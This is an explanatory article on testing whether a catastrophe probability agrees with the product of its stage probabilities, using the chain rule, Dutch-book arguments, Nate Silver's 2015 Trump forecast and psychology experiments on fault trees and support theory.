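# Checking catastrophe probabilities against the steps that make them up

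## How a total probability is checked against its steps

People who study large-scale dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) often state their judgement as a probability, for example a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe before 2050. These estimates are hard to score. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days can later count the wet ones, but a catastrophe of this kind happens at most once, and the estimate is needed before the outcome is known. However, the estimate can be checked for consistency in advance. The same person can estimate the probability of the catastrophe directly, then estimate each step that would lead to it and combine those estimates using the rules of probability. If the two results describe the same event but differ, at least one of them is wrong.

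A *risk estimator* is a person, group or AI system that gives a probability for a harmful event. The *direct estimate* is the estimator's answer to a single question about the whole event. A *stage* is one step in a scenario, with a probability that assumes all earlier steps have happened. The *product estimate* is the result of multiplying the stage probabilities together. A *carving* is one way of dividing the event into stages, causes or time periods.

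The reasoning behind the check goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Researchers now apply the check to language models, partly because it works where no outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used it on a model's forecasts of stock returns up to ten years ahead. Critics of estimating by steps argue that listing many stages is enough to push the product down, an alleged error called the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

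### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. A traveller with a tight connection might put the chance of missing it at 50% given that the first flight leaves late. The notation is P(miss | late), where the bar means "given". If the first flight has a 20% chance of leaving late, then the chance that it leaves late *and* the traveller misses the connection is 20% × 50%, or 10%. In general:

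P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Applied over and over, this gives the chain rule:

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ and … and Sₙ₋₁)

The events need not be independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how human civilisation could end. The 50% already includes any effect of a late departure on the connection.

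An invented scenario has four stages. Before 2050, developers build AI systems that plan and act better than people in nearly every field (80%). Given that, companies and governments hand these systems control over a large share of money, machines and decisions (50%). Given both, some of the systems pursue aims that nobody intended (40%). Given all of that, people fail to stop them and a catastrophe follows (25%). Multiplying the probabilities in order gives 40% after the second stage, 16% after the third and 4% for the whole scenario.

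### What a chain of stages leaves out

That 4% is the probability of a catastrophe that arrives by this one path. The probability of the catastrophe itself needs a second rule, the law of total probability. Divide the future into cases of which exactly one must come true. The probability of an event is then the sum, over all cases, of the probability of the case times the probability of the event in that case:

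P(X) = P(case 1) × P(X | case 1) + P(case 2) × P(X | case 2) + …

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), a study of language models, includes an example about whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper has reported that it will not. Based on its past reports, the newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source and a 74.2% chance of being a careless one. The probability that the plant closes is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The total probability that the plant closes is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

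A four-stage scenario can fail at any of its four stages or run to the end, which gives five possible cases. The table gives the probability of each case in the AI example and an invented chance that the catastrophe happens anyway.

| How far the scenario gets | Probability of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 fails | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
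| Stage 1 happens, stage 2 fails | 40% | 0.75% | 0.3% |
| Stages 1 and 2 happen, stage 3 fails | 24% | 1.25% | 0.3% |
| Stages 1 to 3 happen, stage 4 fails | 12% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| All four stages happen | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 5% |

A product estimate is the "all four" row alone. The other rows hold the *side routes*, the ways in which the catastrophe can happen without every listed stage happening. Perhaps nobody builds the very capable systems of stage one, but a terrorist uses a weaker one to design a pathogen. Or the systems do exactly what their owners want, so that stage three fails, and an owner wants something terrible. The full account is therefore:

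P(catastrophe) = product of the stages + side routes

Sienicki and Sienicki's own accounting has this form. One term covers permanent losses to humanity that come with a civilisation-scale disaster, and a second covers those that come without one, such as humans slowly giving up their influence over events. They note that leaving out the second term amounts to assuming its probability is zero.

Unless that assumption holds, the product is only a lower bound on the total. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the estimates from his premises as lower bounds because such catastrophes can occur without all the premises being true. The product equals the total when every stage is logically necessary for the event. An estimator can ensure this by asking only about catastrophes in which AI systems with wide control pursue unintended aims, but the estimate then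 covers fewer catastrophes. The stages together must also guarantee a catastrophe. If stage four had ended at "people fail to stop them", without "and a catastrophe follows", the product could have been too high.

Side routes can add substantially to the total, though they are easy to dismiss because each looks improbable. In the example, the scenario breaks off somewhere with probability 96%, so an average risk of about 1% in those futures adds about one percentage point to a product of 4%. Side routes matter more as the chain gets longer and its product gets smaller, and for a very long chain their combined probability can easily exceed the product.

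### Measuring the gap

Suppose the estimator who gave these numbers had earlier put the probability of the whole catastrophe at 10%. That direct estimate is twice the 5% rebuilt from the steps, a difference of 5 percentage points.

The gap in percentage points is a poor measure of how much two estimates disagree, because the same gap matters more near 0% or 100%. An estimator who wavers between 50% and 45% has hardly changed her mind, while one who wavers between 5.1% and 0.1% has moved from about one chance in twenty to one in a thousand. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares two forecasters who each estimate the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should sum to 100%. One answers 50% and 60%, and the other answers 89% and 1%. Both totals are off by ten points, but the second forecaster's answers are more inconsistent,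 because 89% for the event means odds of about 8 to 1, while 1% for its opposite implies odds of 99 to 1.

Odds are the better yardstick, and their natural logarithm, the *log-odds*, turns ratios into distances:

log-odds of p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

On this scale, as Potash puts it, a move from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 33% to 50%. Each is a step of about 0.7. The *decomposition gap* is then

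gap = log-odds of the direct estimate − log-odds of the rebuilt estimate

where the rebuilt estimate includes the side routes. A positive gap means that the direct estimate is higher. In the example, 10% is odds of 1 to 9, with a logarithm of −2.20, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19, with a logarithm of −2.94. The gap is about 0.75, which means that the direct odds are a little more than twice the rebuilt ones. The same five points between 50% and 45% would make a gap of 0.20, and between 5.1% and 0.1% a gap of about 4.

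The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so Potash treats every answer below 1% as 1% and every answer above 99% as 99%. This is sensible for his test questions, whose true answers mostly lie well inside those limits. It would be a bad choice for catastrophes, because it would erase the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

### Why the two figures must agree

The classic argument for why a mismatch between the numbers matters uses a bet. Suppose the estimator will buy or sell bets at prices that match her probabilities. A bettor stakes $4 with her on stage one, which she puts at 80%, so a fair bet returns $5 if he wins. They agree in advance that he will stake the full return from each stage on the next. The $5 would become $10 at stage two (50%), $25 at stage three (40%) and $100 at stage four (25%). If any stage fails, the later bets are off. The bettor also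 spends $1 on a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe comes by a side route.

He has now spent $5 and holds a claim that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens by any path. He sells the estimator an identical claim for $10, a price she accepts because her direct estimate is 10%. If the catastrophe happens, they owe each other $100, and otherwise neither owes anything, so she loses $5 either way.

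A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that such a set exists against anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse, that someone whose prices obey the rules cannot face a guaranteed loss, given suitable limits on the bets. De Finetti called probabilities that are safe from a Dutch book *coherent*, and *coherence* here means only agreement with the rules of probability.

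The same argument applies if the catastrophe is divided into seven stages instead of four, or by cause or decade. The bettor can bet on the parts instead of the whole, and he is sure to profit whenever the parts together cost more or less than the whole. Coherent probabilities must therefore give the same total however the catastrophe is divided. If two divisions give different totals, the probabilities are incoherent, even if nobody has estimated the total directly.

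The argument is weak as practical advice, because nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction and the estimator can refuse to gamble. The Stanford entry adds that the bettor could reverse all his bets and give her a sure gain. It finds the more defensible reading in Ramsey, who wrote that an incoherent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". This also happens outside betting. A government that acts on any risk above 7% will act if it asks the estimator in the example for the total, but not if it asks her for the steps.

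Another argument is based on accuracy and doesn't involve bets. *Bayesian Epistemology*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, explains that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is another set that comes closer to the truth whatever happens. The entry's example of incoherence is a person who gives 75% to a claim and 30% to its opposite. Suppose she lowers each by 2.5 points, to 72.5% and 27.5%. The sum of the squared distances from the truth then falls slightly in both cases, from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if the claim is true and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if it is false.

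### Coherent and wrong

A coherent estimator can still be a bad one. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are absurd, but they are consistent with one another, so no bettor could make a Dutch book against this person. Similarly, one coherent estimator can put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 90%.

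Coherence is also easy to fake. An estimator who works out the product, adds the side routes and then reports the sum as her "direct" estimate will show no gap. The comparison is informative only if she reaches the two answers separately. Andrews and Sarkar found that a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave measurably incoherent answers when they asked it about fourteen related events in separate sessions, but nearly all the incoherence disappeared when they put all fourteen into one question.

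A gap between the direct estimate and the rebuilt one proves that at least one of them is wrong. Potash points out that the gap can never exceed the sum of their errors, all measured in log-odds. With a gap of 0.75, at least one estimate must therefore be off by 0.37 or more. If the true probability is about 7%, both are off by about that amount, and at any other true probability, one of them is off by more.

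A conflict between a total probability and its steps does not establish which of them is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts cannot both be right, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. A natural repair is to set both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it worse.

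They then compared repairs on real forecasts by the language model GPT-5.1, measuring error by the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set cut the error by 2.8%, while repairs by a language model without special training for the job raised it by 4.0%, even though both methods removed every inconsistency they measured.

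More coherent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen language models by the coherence of their one-day stock forecasts and again by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. This is a reason to treat incoherence as a warning sign, though the study did not test forecasts of catastrophes.

In the four-stage example, the estimator could close the gap by cutting her direct estimate to 5% or by raising her estimate for the side routes from 1% to 6%. She could instead raise every stage by a little over a fifth of its value, to about 98%, 61%, 49% and 31%, which multiply to 9%. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any of these, but it shows that modest errors in each stage can halve a total if they all point the same way.

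### Innocent reasons for a gap

Some gaps have nothing to do with an estimator's judgement of the risk, and five explanations deserve a look before anyone blames it.

The two questions may be about different events. "Catastrophe", "extinction" and "permanent loss of human control" mean different things, and Sienicki and Sienicki say an assessment must also specify the time span and the evidence. A steady risk that comes to 5% over twenty-five years comes to 9.75% over fifty, so an estimator who considered the next fifty years for the total and the next twenty-five for the stages could produce nearly the whole gap in the example without being inconsistent.

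Someone checking the total may have forgotten the side routes, which lead to the catastrophe without passing through every step. They would then compare the direct estimate of 10% with the product of the steps alone, 4%, instead of the roughly 5% that includes the side routes. This increases the gap in natural log-odds from 0.75 to 0.98.

A subtler fault is that the estimator may not have conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. If she is asked only how likely it is that very capable AI systems will gain wide control before 2050, she should answer 40%, because she must allow for the chance that nobody builds them. Multiplying this by the 80% for building them counts that chance twice. If she answers all four questions this way, she gives 80%, 40%, 16% and 4%. Each answer is correct for the question as she understood it, but their product is 0.2%, a twentieth of the correct figure of 4%.

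People tend to round to multiples of five, which can make their estimates look more inconsistent than they are. If the estimator rounded her direct estimate and her four stages to the nearest five points, and the side routes to the nearest one, then her unrounded figures could have been as close as 7.5% and 6.6%, a gap of only 0.14. Rounding explains less of the inconsistency when answers are more precise. Andrews and Sarkar told their models to answer to four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most $0.00005 of a bettor's profit per dollar at stake. The average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was about forty times that.

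Finally, answers can vary when the same question is repeated. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another is not completely flawed. In a group, the median answers to the stages need not multiply to the median answer for the whole, even when every member is coherent. Repeating a question in the same words may reveal little. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, yet its incoherence rose when Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant remark about a phone battery being at 70%. Potash therefore asks some of his questions in three different wordings. The variation between versions is *rewording noise*. The part of the gap that remains after averaging out this noise is *persistent incoherence*, which asking again does not remove.

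## Nate Silver's six-stage estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known argument against multiplying stages began with an election forecast. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, although Trump was leading the polls. Silver's article, "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", described six stages that Trump would have to survive. The page *Multiple stage fallacy* on the explanatory website Arbital lists them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire" (the first two states to vote), "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". In the endgame, party leaders might try to stop Trump at the summer convention, where delegates from the states choose the nominee.

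Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each of the six stages. In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, the statistician Peter Bruce multiplied the six probabilities and got 0.0156, a little under 2%.

Gamblers were less dismissive of Trump's chances. On 6 August 2015, The Washington Times (2015) reported that the betting website Bovada had him at 7 to 1, which implies a probability of 12.5%. Bookmakers build in a profit, so the probabilities implied by the nine prices in the report add up to about 119%. Scaling them down to total 100% leaves Trump with a little over 10%.

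Before Trump won the nomination in July 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made Silver's forecast his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived the first four stages, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, gave him a 75% chance. Silver's estimate of 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance. The market's odds were 3 to 1 in Trump's favour and Silver's were 3 to 1 against, a gap of 2.2 in log-odds.

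The 75% was one reading of a market price that moved a lot. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, combined several markets and found that Trump's chance of nomination rose from 74% to 80% after the votes of 15 March. *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016) reported that his chance on the exchange PredictIt fell from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April. Even 44% is well above 25%, but the gap is then only about 0.9 in natural log-odds.

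### Learning from the stages already passed

Yudkowsky mainly objected that Silver had not raised the probabilities of the later stages enough. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that Trump is a passing fad, who would have a 40% chance of surviving each stage, and a 20% chance that he is a strong candidate, who would have a 90% chance. She gives him a 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% chance of surviving the first stage, the same as Silver does. But strong candidates survive more often than fads, so each stage he survives should raise her estimate that he is a strong candidate.

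| Stage | Chance, before the stage, that he is a strong candidate | Chance that he survives the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 11%, seven times Silver's figure, and the final two stages together come to 72%. Different starting assumptions would give different totals. If she had estimated each stage without imagining the earlier successes, she would have answered 50% every time and ended at 1.6%.

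Silver knew that stage probabilities are conditional. Yudkowsky argued that people who know this can still set the later probabilities too low, because they revise their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, and later Bruce, argued instead that Silver had wrongly treated the stages as independent, like coin tosses. But multiplying the probabilities doesn't require independence, because each 50% can be conditional on Trump having survived the earlier stages. The question is whether 50% was a sensible figure for the fifth stage once he had survived four. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam do add momentum, which the table leaves out, as a reason to doubt that figure. Winning early states helps a candidate win later ones, as well as revealing how strong he already was.

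### Ignoring other routes

A candidate may also win without passing every stage on the list. Rothschild reports that in mid-March 2016 the markets gave Trump a 64% chance of winning on the convention's first ballot and a 16% chance of falling short of a majority but winning a contested convention. If passing "Delegate accumulation" means arriving with a majority, a fifth of Trump's total 80% chance came from winning without passing that stage.

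Including such a route would also have raised Silver's August estimate. On his numbers, Trump had a 3.1% chance of surviving the first four stages and failing at the fifth. The March prices imply that Trump would win about 44% of contested conventions (16 out of 36). Applying that rate to the 3.1% adds 1.4 percentage points to Silver's 1.6% estimate, nearly doubling it.

Yudkowsky doubted that neglected routes had played a critical part in Silver's forecast, though he had often seen them matter elsewhere. The Arbital page still gives an example from the same campaign. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a convention fight, never took place. But skipping a stage has the same effect on the product as passing it with certainty, so the example suggests that 50% was too low for the last stage rather than identifying a route Silver had missed.

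Silver later examined side routes himself. Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016) records that on 1 April 2016, bettors on the exchange Betfair gave Trump a 56% chance of the nomination and gave the convention a 63% chance of needing more than one ballot. A first-ballot win could therefore account for at most 37 points of Trump's 56, and at least 19 had to come from later ballots. This implied that Trump had about a 30% chance of winning if the convention went past the first ballot. Silver thought this "probably wrong", since party delegates would be likely to desert Trump once they could. The prices were consistent with each other, but by comparing the total with its parts, Silver had found that they depended on an assumption he didn't believe.

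### Avoiding probabilities near 0 or 1

Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was that people like to give moderate probabilities. A figure such as 80% sounds confident without sounding reckless, but a string of such figures shrinks fast:

| Probability of each stage | Product of 3 stages | Product of 6 stages | Product of 12 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
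| 70% | 34% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

An estimator who never gives a stage more than 90% cannot give a six-stage event more than about 53%, however likely the event is. An overall estimate of 90% would require an average of 98.3% per stage, or about 99.5% with twenty stages. Someone who wants a low estimate can therefore get one by adding stages, each with a probability that no reader would dispute.

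The Arbital page warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to the multiple-stage fallacy. The 75% chance that the market gave Trump's nomination in March might have consisted of an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Without a market price to cite, anyone who proposed 90% for the convention would have heard that events people consider 90% likely often fail to happen.

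The same habit of giving moderate answers can also make a product too high. If three stages each have a true probability of 2%, their product is 8 in a million. An estimator who is unwilling to go below 10% for any stage will give 1 in 1,000, which is 125 times too high. Moderate answers make a product too low only when the true stage probabilities are mostly high.

### The case for multiplying anyway

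Yudkowsky concluded that estimating by stages is "a doomed methodology" and that people should stop using it. One answer is that the chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying can't be a fallacy in itself. The mistakes come from assigning the wrong probabilities to the stages, or from leaving out other routes to the outcome.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, had a personal reason to reply, since Yudkowsky had called his estimate of whether cryonics would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics is the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them, and Kaufman had multiplied the chances of getting past each obstacle. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), he pointed out that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He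 put physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, below 0.1%. He had set a threshold before building the model and would have signed up if the result had passed it, so he was not looking for a reason to say no.

Kaufman conceded more on the other points. He agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and absorb all that they would imply, and he called this a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He had tried to allow for this difficulty. For example, he gave a low probability to the obstacle that running a revived mind on a computer might cost too much, because a world that had passed the earlier stages would probably have very cheap computing. He also admitted that an early version of his model had so many "other" categories that they alone came to a 75% chance of failure.

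Kaufman's broader defence was that two failures, one of them disputed, are a poor basis for condemning a method. He gave the example of businesses, which often estimate what share of people will complete a process by estimating the share that gets through each step. He says that this works fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. The arithmetic does work there, but the example avoids the difficulty he had just conceded. A shop can count how many of the customers who reached the payment page went on to pay, so its figures for later steps already describe the people who got that far. A forecaster has no such counts for campaigns in which Trump has survived four stages, and has to imagine what one would be like.

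Aron T's *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) tries to separate the good reasons for distrusting estimates that multiply many stages from the bad ones. He thinks such estimates are too low, but that critics overemphasize other routes to the outcome and neglect the links between stages. People judge many stages with the same few rules of thumb, such as "institutions usually respond in time". If a rule fails at three stages, the forecaster should trust it less at the fourth, but she tends to revise only her beliefs about the particular events.

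He adds that her failures are also evidence for whoever disagreed with her. A trader who has lost money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even if her reasons for the four trades are unrelated. Similarly, a sceptic who imagines the first four stages of a scenario coming true is imagining that the people who predicted it have been right four times. She should move towards their view of the fifth stage even if she still can't see why they hold it.

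Aron T supports this with a result about *logical inductors*, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. If a simple procedure generates a series of statements, a logical inductor's probability for the next one, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100% as the series grows. The result concerns the limit of a very long series, so it gives no figure for the fifth stage of six. He also compares reviewers' stage estimates for Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Reviewers who gave one stage a high probability tended to give the others high ones too, with 13 of 15 correlations positive. This suggests that a single outlook influenced each reviewer's answers, but Aron T puts almost no weight on it. Even solid evidence of this kind would not prove his case, because reviewers who had conditioned each stage perfectly on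 the earlier ones could show the same pattern. He also says that he has seen no good evidence that products of stages are too low in practice.

### Inflating a probability with a list of routes

Listing many ways something could happen can lead to the opposite error from the multiple-stage fallacy, an estimate that is too high. Suppose a report names twelve causes of a disaster, no two of which can occur together, and gives each a probability of 5%. The total is 60%, but if the true figure for each is 1%, it should be 12%. A reader may not object to any single 5%, because the difference between 1% and 5% seems small, and an author who wants a high total can keep adding causes. When causes can occur together, adding their probabilities also counts some futures twice.

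Arguments of this kind often contain no numbers. An author writes that a plan could go wrong in many independent ways and leaves the reader to feel that failure is likely. Failure may well be likely, but that depends on how probable each way is and how much they overlap. Psychologists have found a related tendency in experiments, the *unpacking effect*, in which an event seems more probable once its possible causes are spelled out.

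Silver's list of six stages to the nomination is also a list of six points at which Trump could fail. The probabilities of failing at each point are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, which add up to 98.4%. Underestimating his chance of surviving a stage is the same mistake as overestimating his chance of failing there. Critics who dismiss an estimate because it multiplies many stages should therefore be equally wary of one that adds up many dangers. People on both sides of the AI risk debate have used both kinds of list.

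### What Trump's win says about the 2%

An accurate forecaster who gives many events a 2% chance will see about one in fifty of them happen. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, told the business-school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that an outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

Trump's win is still some evidence against Silver's forecast. Someone who had found forecasts of 2% and 10% equally credible in August 2015 should favour the 10% forecast by five to one after the win. But Silver's forecast became an example because it had gone badly. A collection of famous failures will include low probabilities even if low probabilities are usually right, so Kaufman asked for more cases, including successes.

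The market price is slightly more informative, but it isn't conclusive either. Traders in March knew not only that Trump had survived four stages but also by how much he had won and who was still running against him. Silver's implied 25% was an average over all the ways Trump might have got that far, including ones where he barely survived. If that average was right and the market's probabilities were accurate, the price could have been 75% or higher in at most a third of those cases. The price in March was therefore only mildly surprising on Silver's numbers.

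Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam tried to show that the 2% was wrong without relying on the result. Seventeen candidates were running, and each faced a similar series of obstacles. If the same reasoning gave each of them 1.6%, their chances would add up to 27%, although one of them was almost sure to win. Six stages at 50% therefore cannot be right for every candidate, but they could still be right for Trump, since several of the seventeen could each have had a 2% chance. Trump's lead in the polls strengthens the argument, because it would be odd to give the leading candidate less than the average chance of 6%.

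"We didn't just get unlucky," Silver wrote in May 2016, in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Nate Silver*. He blamed the lack of a statistical model behind his early forecasts. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses the suggestion that Silver should have started from 10–12%. An average of about 68% per stage would have produced 10%. The dispute therefore depends on whether Trump's average chance at each stage was nearer to one in two or two in three, which nobody could have settled from the outcome of one campaign.

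### Which errors a comparison would catch

The invented forecaster with two theories about Trump might say 11% when asked about the nomination as a whole. If she then gave 50% for each stage, her product would be 1.6% and her decomposition gap about 2. An interviewer could check whether she had failed to update by asking her to suppose that Trump had survived four stages and to give one probability for the rest of the race. An answer near 72%, rather than the 25% implied by her stage estimates, would show that those estimates had not taken the earlier successes into account. The comparison would not reveal the error if she had never considered that Trump might be a strong candidate, because her direct estimate would then be too low as well.

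Neglected routes also produce a positive gap if the estimator has them in mind when she thinks about the whole event. Asking her for the probability that the event happens even though some stage fails should close the gap. If she considers only the listed path for both estimates, they will agree and both will be too low.

An interviewer can test for a reluctance to give extreme probabilities by splitting the same event into different numbers of stages. Suppose the event's true probability is 90% and the estimator never gives a probability above 90%. She gives 90% when asked directly, but her stage estimates multiply to 73% with three stages and 53% with six. If her answer keeps falling as the number of stages grows, that is good evidence of the reluctance, although poor updating can cause a similar decline.

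The same reluctance can distort the direct estimate. Suppose 50% was correct for each of the six stages, so Trump's chance really was 1.6%, but an estimator who dislikes small numbers directly estimated it at 10%. Her gap would again be about +2, but this time the product would be right. A critic who took every such gap as a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy would correct the product when the error was in the direct estimate.

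Silver's figures allow only a rough comparison. In September 2015, according to Knowledge at Wharton, he put Trump's chance at 5%, which is 1.2 higher in log-odds than the product of his August stage probabilities. But a month of campaigning had passed. On his August numbers, Trump's chance would have risen to 3.1% after one stage and 6.3% after two, so the higher September figure may reflect only Trump's survival up to that point.

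## What experiments on people found about splitting and multiplying

Yudkowsky's complaints about Silver's forecast are claims about how people think, and psychologists have tested claims of this kind since the early 1970s. Their experiments rarely involve catastrophes. Most use questions about cars, patients or games of chance, where researchers know the right answer or can compare people who saw different versions of the same question. The results give reasons to distrust both kinds of estimate, because people who work from a list of causes tend to overlook causes missing from it, and people who judge a whole scenario at once often overestimate its probability.

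### Causes missing from the list

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into the ways it could happen. Safety analysts draw fault trees for systems like nuclear reactors, whose records are too short to show how often accidents happen. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete. They used a car that will not start, a more familiar failure than the reactor core melt they mention as a possible subject.

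The full tree had six named branches and one for "all other problems". One group of students saw this tree and divided 100 failed starts among its seven branches. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Those groups should have moved the share of the missing branches to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the average answers, together with those of professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience:

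| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree A | Students, pruned tree B | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | missing | 41% | 48% |
| Starting system | 20% | missing | 36% | 11% | missing |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | missing | 10% | 23% |
| Ignition system | 14% | missing | 34% | 25% | missing |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | missing | 5% | 7% |
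| Mischief | 5% | missing | 7% | 3% | missing |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% | 6% | 22% |
| Correct share for "all other" | | 47% | 61% | | 44% |

Tree A left out causes that students with the full tree had blamed for 39% of failures. "All other problems" should therefore have risen from 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. That category received about a sixth of the missing probability, and the rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. With tree B, it received a little over a quarter. Among the mechanics, it received about two-fifths. Slovic and his co-authors call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which is a little harsh given these results, though the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members.

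The students had some excuse, because the instructions called the listed branches "major", while warning that they probably did not cover everything. Someone who knew little about cars could reasonably have concluded that whatever was missing was minor. That excuse is weaker for a mechanic, and it doesn't apply to an analyst who drew up the list herself.

Anyone who adds an allowance for side routes to a product of stages faces the same task. Suppose a complete analysis would find four separate routes to a catastrophe at 2% each and give everything else 1%, for a total of 9%. An analyst thinks of only two of the routes, so her allowance for everything else should rise to 5% to cover the other two. If she adds the same share of the missing 4% to her allowance as the students did with tree A, her allowance will be 1.6% and her total 5.6%. If she does as well as the mechanics, her total will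 be 6.6%.

In the car experiment the shares had to add up to 100, so the probability of the missing branches was added to the others. In a catastrophe estimate, it can be counted as "no catastrophe" instead. A second study by the same researchers suggests this, because people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. The list had influenced their judgement of the overall probability, so an interviewer who wants an independent direct estimate should ask for it before showing anyone the steps.

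Experts have also missed ways that real reactors can fail. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where the cables controlling several safety systems ran too close together and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. An analyst who gave each system a 1% chance of failing and multiplied the five figures would have put the chance of all five failing at one in ten billion. If the chance of a fire that made them all fail were one in ten thousand, her estimate would be a million times too low. She should have estimated the chance of each later system failing given that the first had failed.

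### How splitting a category raises its probability

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch of the tree seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such effects. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is A's share of their combined support:

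judged P(A rather than B) = support(A) / (support(A) + support(B))

People usually give more support to a description that names the possibilities than to a vague one that covers them all. Suppose a flight is late for exactly one of three reasons (weather, a mechanical fault or a missing crew), and each has a support of 3 when someone names it. A passenger who considers only the weather groups the other two as "something else" and gives them a combined support of 4 instead of 6, so she puts the probability of weather at 3/7, or 43%. If two other passengers do the same for the fault and the crew, the probabilities of the three named reasons add up to 129%, even though each passenger's own probabilities for her named reason and "something else" add up to 100%.

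Doctors show the same pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random. On average they gave a 14% chance that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave hospital but die within a year, 55% that he would live for between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, but the averages add up to 164%. No physician was inconsistent, since each judged only one outcome, but as a group they would have given very different pictures of the patient depending on which outcome someone asked about.

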